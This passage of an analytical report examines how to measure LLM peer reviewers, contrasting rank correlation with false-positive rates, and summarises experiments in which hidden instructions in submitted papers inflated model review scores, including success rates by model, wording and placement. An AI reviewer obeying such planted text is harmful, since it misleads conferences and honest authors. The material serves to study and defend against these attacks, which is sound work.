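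Rho needs no cutoff and its formula doesn't include the base rate, but its value still depends on which papers are in the sample. A mix of very good and very bad papers is easier to rank than a group of similar ones. Georgantas chose 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 talks, so talks made up a sixth of the sample. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez counted 224 talks among 13,718 ICLR 2026 submissions, or 1.6%. Georgantas's rho of 0.52 would therefore probably be lower on a typical mix of submissions.

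In *DeepInstructor*, Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider correlation unsuitable for review scores, partly because human scores cluster in a narrow range where small differences often mean nothing. They prefer to measure how often a model's score comes close to the human one. This measure is reasonable for checking individual scores, but a model that gave every paper the average score could do well on it without ranking the papers.

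Rho's most serious limitation is that it does not show whether work is good enough. If manipulation raised every score by two points, rho would stay the same, but many more papers would pass a fixed cutoff. Similarly, a teacher could rank exam answers perfectly even if all of them deserved to fail. The argument for ranking is therefore much stronger for a conference with a quota than for an exam with a pass mark.

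A high rho also doesn't mean that a model's criticisms are correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. A model may have a lower rho because it marks a paper down for a real flaw that the human reviewers missed.

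### How well human reviewers agree

A rho of 0.4 looks less poor when compared with the agreement between humans. NeurIPS ran its two-committee experiment in 2014 and again in 2021. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed on 23%, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, who counted withdrawn papers as agreements. Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35%.

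In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The Pearson correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021.

The two committees agreed least about the top papers. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers recommended for talks or other special recognition, 89% of one committee's choices would not have been on the other's list. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the review scores of 414 accepted NeurIPS 2014 papers and their citations seven years later, though higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but both results suggest that the human ranking of strong papers is unreliable. A model's failure to reproduce that ranking is therefore weak evidence against the model.

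Individual reviewers agree much less than committee averages do, because averaging cancels some of their differences. Guo compared one reviewer's rating with the mean of the other two across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions and found a rho of 0.20. Baumann and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.18 between pairs of individual reviewers at ICLR 2026. Both figures use ratings given before the reviewers discussed the papers.

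### Two studies with opposite conclusions

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a free online tool that gives researchers feedback on their papers. It searches for related work and scores a paper on seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of its experiments. In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng used 150 submissions to ICLR 2025 to fit a formula that combines the seven scores into one, then tested it on 147 others. The rank correlation (rho) was 0.42 between the AI and one human reviewer, and 0.41 between two human reviewers. They concluded that the tool was approaching human-level performance.

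With 147 papers, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. The result therefore shows that the tool is broadly comparable to a human reviewer, but it could be somewhat better or worse.

The AI predicted acceptance less well than one human score did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.84. Jiang and Ng call this an uneven comparison because the conference had partly based its decisions on the human scores.

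Baumann and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that current AI systems should not produce reviews. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The models' scores correlated with individual human scores at only 0.15, compared with 0.42 in the other study, but the human reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only 0.14. In both studies, the AI agreed with a human about as well as another human did, and the main difference was how much the humans agreed with one another.

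The choice of correlation coefficient probably does not explain the gap, although Baumann and colleagues used Pearson's r and Jiang and Ng used rho. The two coefficients are often close for review scores. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that, in a test on 50 ICLR papers, one model had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 and a rho of 0.60 with the average human score, while another model was near zero on both.

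Timing is a more likely explanation. Baumann and colleagues used human scores from before the authors replied, and reviewers often move toward a consensus afterward. Jiang and Ng do not specify which scores they used, but final scores should show higher agreement.

The 2014 NeurIPS data also suggest that reviewers on the same committee converge. Cortes and Lawrence's model implies a correlation of about 0.50 between two reviewers of the same paper, after adjusting for leniency. If reviewers on different committees had agreed equally well, averages of three reviewers would have correlated at about 0.75 between committees, but the actual correlation was 0.55.

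The Stanford tool may also be better at ranking. The weights in its formula were learned from human scores, whereas Baumann and colleagues asked general-purpose models for a rating. Correlation with humans also varied by model and was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Baumann and colleagues urge caution about these correlations because the sample was small.

Their comparison of how well real ICLR reviews predicted decisions is more reliable, since it covers 8,015 papers. The AUC was 0.710 for AI scores and 0.822 for human scores. The larger number of human reviews explains part of that gap. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were 0.751 for AI scores and 0.798 for human scores. The committees could also see the AI-generated ratings, so the human scores had less of a built-in advantage than in Jiang and Ng's comparison. The remaining gap suggests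 that human scores predicted decisions somewhat better, unless committees gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

Baumann and colleagues' other objection is that scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated with each other at 0.49, far more strongly than the human scores did. Averaging reviewers' scores improves the ranking much more when the reviewers make different mistakes than when they share the same ones. A panel of AI reviewers might therefore do worse than a panel of humans, even if one AI reviewer matches one human.

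### Results from newer reviewers

Older models were barely able to separate accepted papers from rejected ones. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 400 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024. Their test statistics imply an average AUC of between 0.57 and 0.63 for the three models and 0.87 for the human scores. Newer systems do considerably better:

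| Reviewer | Papers | Human reference | Rho | Rho for one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 147, ICLR 2025 | One reviewer | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| ScholarPeer | 1,786, ICLR 2020–2025 | Human ranking | 0.43 | – |
| AIPR with GPT-5.4-mini | 300, ICLR 2026 | Mean rating | 0.52 | – |
| AIPR with GPT-5.4 | 100, ICLR 2026 | Mean rating | 0.60 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99, ICLR 2027 | Mean of two reviewers | 0.44 | 0.23 |
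| GPT-6 Astra | 119, ICLR 2027 | Mean of two reviewers | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119, ICLR 2027 | Mean of two reviewers | 0.31 | 0.14 |

These values are not directly comparable, because an average of several human ratings is less noisy than a single rating and so easier to match. If a model correlates with one human at r, and two humans correlate with each other at h, the model's correlation with the average of k humans is approximately:

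r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)h)

For the Stanford tool, this gives a correlation of about 0.54 with an average of three reviewers, so AIPR's 0.52 is not evidence that AIPR ranks papers better.

Georgantas, who tested the commercial reviewing system AIPR, works for the company behind it, but he fixed his hypotheses before comparing any scores with the conference's decisions. He also tested GPT-5.4 with a single paragraph of instructions. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the full system on the same 100 papers. That difference could be due to chance, so most of the ranking ability seems to come from the underlying model.

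ScholarPeer, developed at Google, searches the literature for missing comparisons and earlier work before it writes a review. Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (*ScholarPeer*, 2026) found that it ranked papers slightly better than the other systems they tested, which had rhos of 0.28 to 0.40. Their sample is the largest in the table, but the papers, and the decisions on many of them, had been public for years.

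A model may remember such papers from its training. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of ICLR 2026 papers, and it named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. The earlier Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognized, when about five acceptances would have been expected. High correlations on old papers may therefore partly reflect memory.

Guo avoided the problem of known decisions by testing models on ICLR 2027 submissions that were still under review. For each paper, Guo compared the model and one human reviewer with the average of the other two reviewers. All three models in the table had a higher rho than the single human, by about 0.2, but the margins of error were wide enough that each advantage could be due to chance.

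The models' percentiles were also finer than the humans' four-point ratings, which could have favored the models. When Guo reduced the percentiles to four levels, their advantage stayed about the same, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it became statistically significant. This is the best evidence so far that a current model can rank papers at least as well as one human reviewer. Guo plans to compare the rankings with ICLR's own decisions, due on December 16, 2026.

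## How a change in scores moves the two measures apart

All the rank correlations so far come from papers that researchers had not manipulated. Manipulation changes the scores, and the effect on rho and the FPR depends on which scores change, by how much, and whether the conference uses a fixed cutoff or a quota. A small invented example lets us work out each effect by hand.

Ten papers, A to J, appear below in their true order, which is the order in the reference judgment. Only A, B and C deserve acceptance. An LLM reviewer scores the papers, and the conference accepts everything that scores 6 or higher. The table shows the clean scores and four ways in which they might change:

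| Paper | Clean | Every score rises by 1 | Only J rises | Scores below 6 become 6 | Detector marks down A, C and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| B | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1 |
| D | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6 | 5.8 |
| E | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1 |
| F | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6 | 5.0 |
| G | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 5.2 |
| H | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6 | 4.0 |
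| I | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 6 | 4.4 |
| J | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

With clean papers, the reviewer ranks A and J correctly and swaps four pairs of neighbors (B and C, D and E, F and G, H and I). Eight papers are therefore each one place off, so Σd² = 8 and rho = 1 − 48/990 = 0.95. The conference accepts A, B, C and E. E is the only one of the seven undeserving papers to be accepted, so the FPR is 1/7, or 14%.

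### Every score rises

Suppose every author rewords their paper and every score rises by one point. The ranks stay the same, so rho is still 0.95. But D, F and G now score 6.8, 6.0 and 6.2, which is enough to pass. With E, that makes four false positives, so the FPR rises to 4/7 (57%).

Rho does not change if the new scores rank the papers in the same order as the old ones. The FPR rises with each undeserving paper that the increase in scores lifts over the cutoff. A rise of half a point would have let in only D. Raising the cutoff to 7 is enough to restore the original decisions.

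Researchers who want an LLM's scores to match human ones rely on the same property. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods, which use a small set of human-scored examples to convert a model's scores to the human scale. The comparison covered four LLMs and five collections of AI-written text that people had rated. Most methods brought the scores significantly closer to the human ones, but the median rho was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

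Subasic and colleagues explain that a conversion that never gives a higher-scored item a lower result cannot reorder items. It can still merge different scores into one, however, and the resulting ties can change rho. Rho is certain to stay the same only if the conversion also keeps unequal scores unequal.

One of the methods, quantile matching, replaces each model score with the human score at the same percentile. For example, if a model scores its top 30% of papers 7 or higher and humans score theirs 6 or higher, a 7 becomes a 6. With a fixed cutoff, the model then accepts about as many papers as the humans would, so the cutoff works like a quota. Quantile matching would correct a general rise in scores only if it learned the conversion from papers that authors had manipulated to the same degree. A conversion learned from clean papers would leave the inflation in place.

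### One score rises

Now suppose only J's author cheats, and J's score jumps from 3.5 to 8.5. J moves from last place to first, nine places from where it belongs, and adds 81 to Σd². The other papers each drop one place, which puts C, E, G and I in their correct positions, A one place out, and B, D, F and H two places out. Together they add 17. Rho falls to 1 − 588/990 = 0.41. The FPR rises only to 2/7, because J adds one false positive.

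When some papers gain and others don't, the loss in rho depends mainly on how far the papers move in the ranking, while the FPR depends only on whether they cross the cutoff. If manipulation had instead raised D's score by 0.2 points, D would have reached 6.0 and passed. It would still rank below E, so rho would stay at 0.95. The FPR would be 2/7, the same as when J moves to the top.

No cutoff can repair J's jump. J now outscores A, so any cutoff that rejects J rejects every other paper too.

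### Scores become equal

In the next case, the reviewer raises every failing score (below 6) to exactly 6. The conference accepts all ten papers, so the FPR is 7/7. Six papers now tie for fifth to tenth place, so each has a rank of 7.5. Pearson's r on the ranks gives a rho of 60.5/√(82.5 × 65) = 0.83.

A rho of 0.83 would look excellent in a published study, although the reviewer no longer rejects anything. Rho stays high because no two papers have changed places and the top four still have different scores, but the reviewer can no longer separate the bottom six. The FPR depends on the value of the tied scores. If every score below 5.9 had been raised to 5.9, the ranks and rho would be the same, but the FPR would have stayed at 1/7.

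*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports a milder effect in real reviews. Scores in reviews written entirely by LLMs were higher than those in human reviews at every level of paper quality, and they barely rose from the worst papers to the best.

Scores compressed into a narrow range can still preserve the order of articles if they are fine-grained enough. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) illustrates this with four articles that human experts rate 4, 3, 2 and 1. An LLM scores each article five times, and its averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. These averages put the articles in the correct order, although only the second matches its expert rating. Rounding them to whole numbers would give all four articles a 3 and erase the order.

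### Good papers lose points

The last change comes from a defense, a detector that wrongly flags A, C and E as manipulated. The conference sets their scores to 1, and only B still passes. The FPR improves to 0/7, but the conference has rejected two of its three deserving papers, for an FNR of 2/3. A, C and E share ninth place, and rho drops to −3.5/√(82.5 × 80.5) = −0.04, so the ranking is no better than a random one.

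With a fixed cutoff, lowering scores cannot raise the FPR, no matter which papers lose points. Readers therefore cannot interpret a low FPR after a defense without the FNR or rho.

These are the results for all five sets of scores with the cutoff of 6:

| Scores | Rho | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 1/7 | 0/3 | 90% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.95 | 4/7 | 0/3 | 60% |
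| Only J rises | 0.41 | 2/7 | 0/3 | 80% |
| Scores below 6 become 6 | 0.83 | 7/7 | 0/3 | 30% |
| Detector marks down A, C and E | −0.04 | 0/7 | 2/3 | 80% |

The ranking correlation (rho) falls the most in the only case where the false-positive rate (FPR) improves. Accuracy is 80% both when the conference accepts its worst paper and when it rejects two of its best.

### The same scores under a quota

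Both decision rules have real counterparts. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023), a mathematical study of how acceptance policies affect authors, treats score thresholds as a very natural choice for a conference. *Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) points out that colleges, employers and major computer science conferences have limited places, so they would not accept correspondingly more applicants even if every applicant improved.

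Suppose the conference in the example accepts its three highest-scored papers instead of using a cutoff:

| Scores | Papers accepted | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A, B, C | 0/7 | 0/3 |
| Every score rises by 1 | A, B, C | 0/7 | 0/3 |
| Only J rises | A, C, J | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| Scores below 6 become 6 | A, B, C | 0/7 | 0/3 |
| Detector marks down A, C and E | B, D, G | 2/7 | 2/3 |

The two changes that changed the FPR most under the cutoff do no harm under the quota. J's jump does more harm than it did under the cutoff, because J takes B's place instead of being accepted alongside B. The detector's mistakes lowered the FPR under the cutoff but raise it under the quota, because D and G get the places that A and C lost.

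How far the two measures can diverge depends on the decision rule. Under a fixed cutoff, the FPR can rise from 0 to 100% while rho stays at 1. A perfect ranking does guarantee an FPR of zero if papers are accepted by quota and the quota equals the number of deserving papers.

Under a quota, ties can do harm only when some of the tied papers get in and others don't. If every score below 7 had become 7, nine papers would have tied for the two places after A. Seven of the nine are undeserving, so a random draw would admit about 1.6 of them on average, for an FPR of 22%.

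Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much such ties harm selection in another setting. GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 questions, and the answer with the highest score was chosen. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing by them achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Two answers to the same question tied 67% of the time, so the choice was often random.

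Besides the ties, another problem was that much of the 0.47 correlation came from agreement about which questions had good answers in general. That agreement doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same question. A conference with separate quotas for different fields could have the same problem if a model mainly recognizes that one field's papers are stronger than another's.

Asking the model directly which of two answers was better often recovered the information hidden by ties. In a separate test by Landesberg on 7,000 pairs of answers, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. A conference with many tied papers at its acceptance cutoff could also try direct comparisons, though an author who can inflate a paper's score may also be able to make it win a comparison.

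### How the share of cheaters matters

J's jump cost so much rho because one paper in ten is a large share. At a conference with 1,000 papers and 300 places, suppose the reviewer ranks every clean paper perfectly. The authors of the ten worst papers then cheat so well that their papers take the top ten places, in the same order among themselves. Each cheater climbs 990 places and each honest paper falls 10, so:

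Σd² = 10 × 990² + 990 × 10² = 9,900,000

Every cheater succeeds completely, yet both measures look reassuring. Rho falls only from 1 to 0.94, and ten of the 700 undeserving papers get in, for an FPR of 1.4%.

The same reasoning works for any number of cheaters. If the worst k of n papers move to the top, Σd² = nk(n − k), and the formula for rho simplifies to:

rho = 1 − 6k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

| Cheaters among 1,000 papers | Rho | FPR | Share of accepted papers that cheated |
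|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 28.6% | 66.7% |

Statisticians have studied the same problem in terms of outliers, which are data points that lie far from the pattern of the rest. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) summarizes a finding by Croux and Dehon that even the most damaging outliers have little effect on rho when they make up 1% of the data, but an appreciable effect at 5%. Kendall's tau is less affected. In the example, 50 cheaters would lower tau to 0.81 and rho to 0.71.

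*Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2017) reports that the smallest share of outliers that can bring a perfect rho down to zero is 20.6%. In the example, about 21% of authors must cheat to do the same. The threshold is slightly higher because cheating authors only push bad papers up, whereas the most damaging outliers also push good ones down.

Rho's resistance to outliers, which is useful when the outliers are data errors, is a drawback when they are the cheaters a researcher wants to catch. Real reviewers also don't start from a perfect ranking. If rho were 0.5 before the cheating, ten cheaters would lower it by only about 0.045, which is easy to mistake for chance.

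A quota prevents the most extreme gap between the measures. A fixed cutoff can admit every undeserving paper while rho stays at 1, but if undeserving papers took all 300 places under a quota, rho could be at most 0.68.

### Separate figures for manipulated papers

Rho and the FPR both cover all the papers, so a few cheaters barely affect them. For a fixed cutoff, the overall FPR is a weighted average:

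FPR = c × FPR of manipulated papers + (1 − c) × FPR of clean papers

Here c is the share of undeserving papers whose authors cheated, which is 10 of 700 in the example of 1,000 papers. The average FPR of 1.4% doesn't show that the rate is 100% for the manipulated papers and zero for the clean ones.

Researchers therefore need to report two figures for manipulated papers alone, the average change in rank and the share that cross the acceptance line. For the ten manipulated papers, these are 990 places and 100%. The second figure should count only papers that started below the line, because the others would have been accepted anyway. Researchers also need to say where the line was, since a climb of two places can be enough for one paper to cross it and a climb of 200 too little for another.

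Researchers who study attacks on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, already report separate figures for the item that an attacker promotes. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) describes the two usual measures, which are the share of ordinary users whose top recommendations include the item and the rise in its predicted rating. The study uses the rise in rating, divided by the largest possible change, partly because whether an item enters the top recommendations depends on many factors besides the attack.

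A similar adjustment would be useful for papers. A paper that already scores 8 out of 10 can gain at most two points, so a small rise doesn't necessarily mean the manipulation was weak.

An evaluation should also count the honest papers that lose their places. In the example, these are the ten ranked 291 to 300, which only narrowly deserved acceptance. A conference with a fixed score cutoff would have accepted them along with the manipulated papers.

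### Manipulating every paper or only a few

Many experiments manipulate every paper in the sample and compare the scores before and after. This measures how easily text can sway the model, or what would happen if everyone cheated, but not what a few cheaters would gain against honest competitors. That gain can be larger or smaller than the measured effect.

With the cutoff, the FPR is 4/7 when all ten papers gain a point and 2/7 when only D does, so a test that raises every paper's score overstates the damage that one cheater does. With the quota, raising every score by a point doesn't change which papers are accepted. But if only D gains a point, its 6.8 beats B's 6.5 and D takes B's place, which a test that raises every score would miss.

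In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on ICLR 2024 papers, with GPT-4o as the reviewer. They first put hidden instructions in every paper. In one reviewing system, the average rating rose from 5.33 to 7.99, and the ratings' spread around the average shrank from 0.60 to 0.17. That resembles the case where scores become equal, though a second model had inferred the ratings from the written reviews and may have caused some of the narrowing. In two other systems, the average also rose but the spread more than doubled, which suggests that the instructions worked much better on some papers than on others.

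In the other test, Ye and colleagues replaced a random 5% of the human reviews with manipulated LLM reviews and ranked the papers again. About 12% of the papers in the top 30% lost their places to papers that had ranked lower. If the top 30% under human reviews were the deserving papers, that would be a false-negative rate of about 12% and a false-positive rate of about 5%.

If each paper has four reviews, manipulating 5% of reviews would leave nearly a fifth of papers with at least one manipulated review. Replacing human reviews with unmanipulated LLM reviews also moved some papers out of the top 30%, though fewer, so manipulation did not cause all of the 12%. Because the reviews were chosen at random, some of the inflated ratings went to papers that were already near the top without them.

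A researcher who has clean and manipulated scores for the same papers can run both tests without calling the model again. For the second test, the researcher gives a random selection of, say, 1% of the papers their manipulated scores, keeps the clean scores for the rest, and ranks the whole list again. Repeating this many times with different shares of manipulated papers would show how quickly the damage grows as the share rises.

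No such test can measure how common manipulation is in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, warn against treating proof that a manipulation works as evidence of how common it is. They add that a higher score for unchanged content shows only that the model is sensitive to presentation, and is not by itself evidence of an effect on a conference's decisions. Lin's 18 preprints are known cases, and there is no reliable way to turn that count into a rate.

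### Who gains from cheating

Whether a few authors cheat or all do depends partly on what they can gain. Liu and colleagues analyzed a contest in which applicants choose how much effort to put into raising their scores and a school admits a fixed number. They proved that, in equilibrium, each applicant's chance of admission is the same as if nobody made an effort, because competitors match each other's effort.

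In such a contest, the effort is wasted from the applicants' point of view, but none of them can safely stop. If every author except B's gains a point in the ten-paper example, B drops to fifth and loses its slot to E. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of journals, where authors compete for scarce slots by spending resources on presentation. Each author has a private reason to spend them, but collectively they are wasted.

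The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that all applicants face the same costs and that the same effort raises a stronger applicant's score more. Manipulation probably violates both assumptions. A's author gains nothing from a higher score and risks a penalty if the organizers notice, whereas J's author has no other way to get the paper accepted. Weak papers' scores also seem easier to inflate.

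Gal and colleagues tested rejected conference papers because their authors have the strongest incentive to cheat. Among papers that the model originally rated below 4 out of 10, the best of three kinds of reworded abstract produced a significant score increase more than half the time, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points. For papers rated from 4 to just under 7, it succeeded less than 30% of the time and added about 0.75 points.

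A smaller gain can matter more than a larger one if it lifts a paper past the cutoff. With a cutoff of 6, a paper that rises from 5.5 to 6.25 passes, while one that rises from 3 to 4.25 still fails. The average gains would narrow the gap between weak and borderline papers without reversing their order. But nearly half of the weak papers had no significant gain, so the weak papers that did gain would overtake others that were as good or better.

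Money may also matter. For one paper that had resisted the cheaper attempt, Gal and colleagues found that spending about 17 times as much raised the rating by roughly another point. If authors differ in what they can spend and in what they stand to gain, scores are unlikely to rise uniformly. In the model of *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, authors decide whether to submit based on how strict the conference is. If inflated scores made a fixed cutoff easier to pass, the conference would therefore also attract weaker papers.

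## What manipulation does to scores, acceptance and rank in experiments

Experiments on manipulation usually report how far scores rise or how many more papers pass. The false-positive rate (FPR) is instead the share of papers rejected by the reference judgment that pass. None of the main experiments reports this rate before and after the manipulation, but some give enough information to set limits on it. One simulation also measures the effect on a conference's ranking.

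### Hidden instructions in 898 papers

Li and colleagues had each of their 12 models review the 898 papers twice, once unaltered and once with a short hidden instruction. A human reader would see an ordinary notice in place of the instruction, but software that extracts the text would pass the instruction to the model. For each model, the researchers counted the papers that scored below 8 without the instruction and 8 or more with it.

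Across all three conferences, the share was 67% for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.8% for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 mini. Li and colleagues also give 71% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is higher than the model's share at any single conference (65%, 69% and 63%). Weighting those three figures by the number of papers gives about 66%.

These percentages are hard to compare because each model's own clean scores determine which papers count as low-scored. The NeurIPS 2022 results show how much this matters:

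| Model | Papers with a clean score below 8 | Share of those lifted to 8 or more | Lifted papers as a share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.0% | 94.1% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 68.6% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 63.3% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.7% | 52.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.3% | 8.0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The attack succeeded most often on GPT-4o mini, but that model had already scored 72% of the clean papers 8 or higher. The instruction therefore lifted fewer papers than it did with GPT-4.1 mini, where it succeeded only about half the time. Some percentages also come from very few papers. Llama-3.3-70B gave only eight ICLR 2025 papers a score below 8, and the instruction lifted three of them.

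A low-scored paper may also deserve acceptance. Li and colleagues drew the ICLR 2025 papers equally from rejected papers and three grades of accepted ones, so ICLR had accepted about three quarters of the sample. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of the sample below 8, so ICLR had also accepted about three quarters of these low-scored papers. The next rating above 6 on the ICLR scale is 8, so a paper that rose from 6 to 8 would have passed a cutoff of 6 without manipulation.

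The NeurIPS 2022 figures give a lower bound on the true FPR, because NeurIPS had accepted about half of those papers. Suppose a conference accepts every paper that scores 8 or more, and manipulation never lowers such a paper's score below 8. With GPT-4o mini as the reviewer, it would accept 72% of the clean papers and 98% of the manipulated ones. Deserving papers account for at most 50 percentage points of each figure, so undeserving papers account for at least 22 points of the first and 48 of the second. Since undeserving papers are half the sample, the FPR is at least 44% for clean papers and 96% for manipulated ones.

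GPT-5.4 would accept only about 3% of the manipulated papers, so its FPR could be at most 6%. But it would also reject at least 94% of the deserving papers, so its low FPR at this cutoff comes mainly from strictness. The instruction raised scores for only 9.5% of the papers GPT-5.4 had scored low, compared with 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is better evidence of its resistance. Li and colleagues counted rises but not falls, so some of the 9.5% may be ordinary variation.

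Newer models are not always more resistant to manipulation. OpenAI's models became much more resistant between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 2.5 Flash from a year earlier. None of the 12 models is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Guo tested on clean papers.

The result also depends heavily on the instruction's wording and position. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the share of low-scored papers raised to 8 or more ranged from 32% to 100% across five wordings, and from 48% to 87% across four positions in the paper. Repeating the instruction did not consistently increase the effect. The main results come from one wording in one position, so a model that resisted that instruction might still be affected by one worded or placed differently.

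Hidden instructions may also soften a review without changing its score. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score for only about 10% of its low-scored papers, but listed fewer weaknesses for 39% of them. Li and colleagues interpret this as a real effect on the written criticism. Some of the drop could be chance, because two reviews of the same paper can list different numbers of weaknesses, and the study had no second set of clean reviews for comparison.

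### The ceiling effect

A reviewer that accepts almost everything leaves an attack little to add. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested ten models on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with text asking for a favorable review, and with text asking for an unfavorable one. Keuper counted any rating of 6 or higher as an acceptance. These are the acceptance rates for seven of the models:

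| Model | No added text | Favorable text | Unfavorable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The rise in acceptance understates Mistral Medium's vulnerability because its acceptance rate was already 99% before manipulation. Favorable text raised that rate by one point, the most possible, and raised GPT-5 mini's by 46. Unfavorable text cut Mistral Medium's rate from 99% to zero, so it followed the added text as fully as GPT-5 mini did. Testing an attack in both directions is a simple way to detect this ceiling effect.

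Another way is to divide the gain by the largest possible gain. This gives 100% for both GPT-5 mini and Mistral Medium, but 9% for Ministral 8B, which gained one point out of a possible 11. The ratio is unreliable when the largest possible gain is small, because a rounding error in the acceptance rate can then change it greatly.

Keuper's acceptance rates cover all the papers, so they are not FPRs, but they also limit what the FPRs can be. According to Ye and colleagues, ICLR accepts around 30% of submissions. If the other 70% are undeserving, Mistral Medium, which accepts 99 of every 100 clean papers, must accept at least 69 of the 70 undeserving ones. Its FPR is therefore about 99% before anyone manipulates a paper. For GPT-5 mini, the clean FPR must be between 34% and 77%. With favorable text, both models accept every paper, so their FPR is 100%.

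An attack therefore does almost no further harm to Mistral Medium's decisions at this cutoff, because the model already fails to filter out bad papers. But it could still harm the ranking. For example, a model that accepts 99% of papers may give the better ones 8 and the weaker ones 6. An attack that raised the weaker papers' scores to 8 would erase that difference without changing the acceptance rate.

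Only two of the ten models had acceptance rates above 95% before any attack, and two more reached 94%, although Keuper's abstract describes rates above 95% "in many models". Three others, including Llama 3.1 70B, accepted 14% or less, and the added text hardly affected them. This is weak evidence that they resist manipulation, because more than half of their ratings were numbers that are not on ICLR's scale. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. If so, the models that are most usable as reviewers would also be the most vulnerable to attack.

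The two experiments gave different results for GPT-5 mini. Keuper's favorable text must have raised its rating for at least 46% of papers, but in Li and colleagues' test its score rose for only 10% to 20% of the low-scored papers, depending on the conference. The second figure includes any rise, so the difference in cutoffs cannot explain the gap. A more likely reason is that Keuper put the added text in the message to the model, ahead of the paper, where it is easier to mistake for the user's own request. Li and colleagues hid it inside the PDF, which is closer to what an author can do.

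### Hidden text in rejected papers

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested hidden text on 50 rejected papers, most of them submitted to ICLR 2025. They compared their own reviewing system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, with three older systems that run on OpenAI models. They report average scores, not the number of papers above a cutoff. That number would give a true FPR, because all the papers had been rejected.

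Teo and colleagues recorded the score that each system gave and also had GPT-4.1 infer a score from the written review:

| System | Own score, clean | Own score, manipulated | Inferred score, clean | Inferred score, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 6.44 | 6.70 | 7.30 | 8.00 |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 6.68 | 8.00 | 7.16 | 7.88 |
| AgentReview | 5.68 | 6.11 | 5.51 | 7.19 |
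| LLM-Review | – | – | 6.88 | 9.30 |

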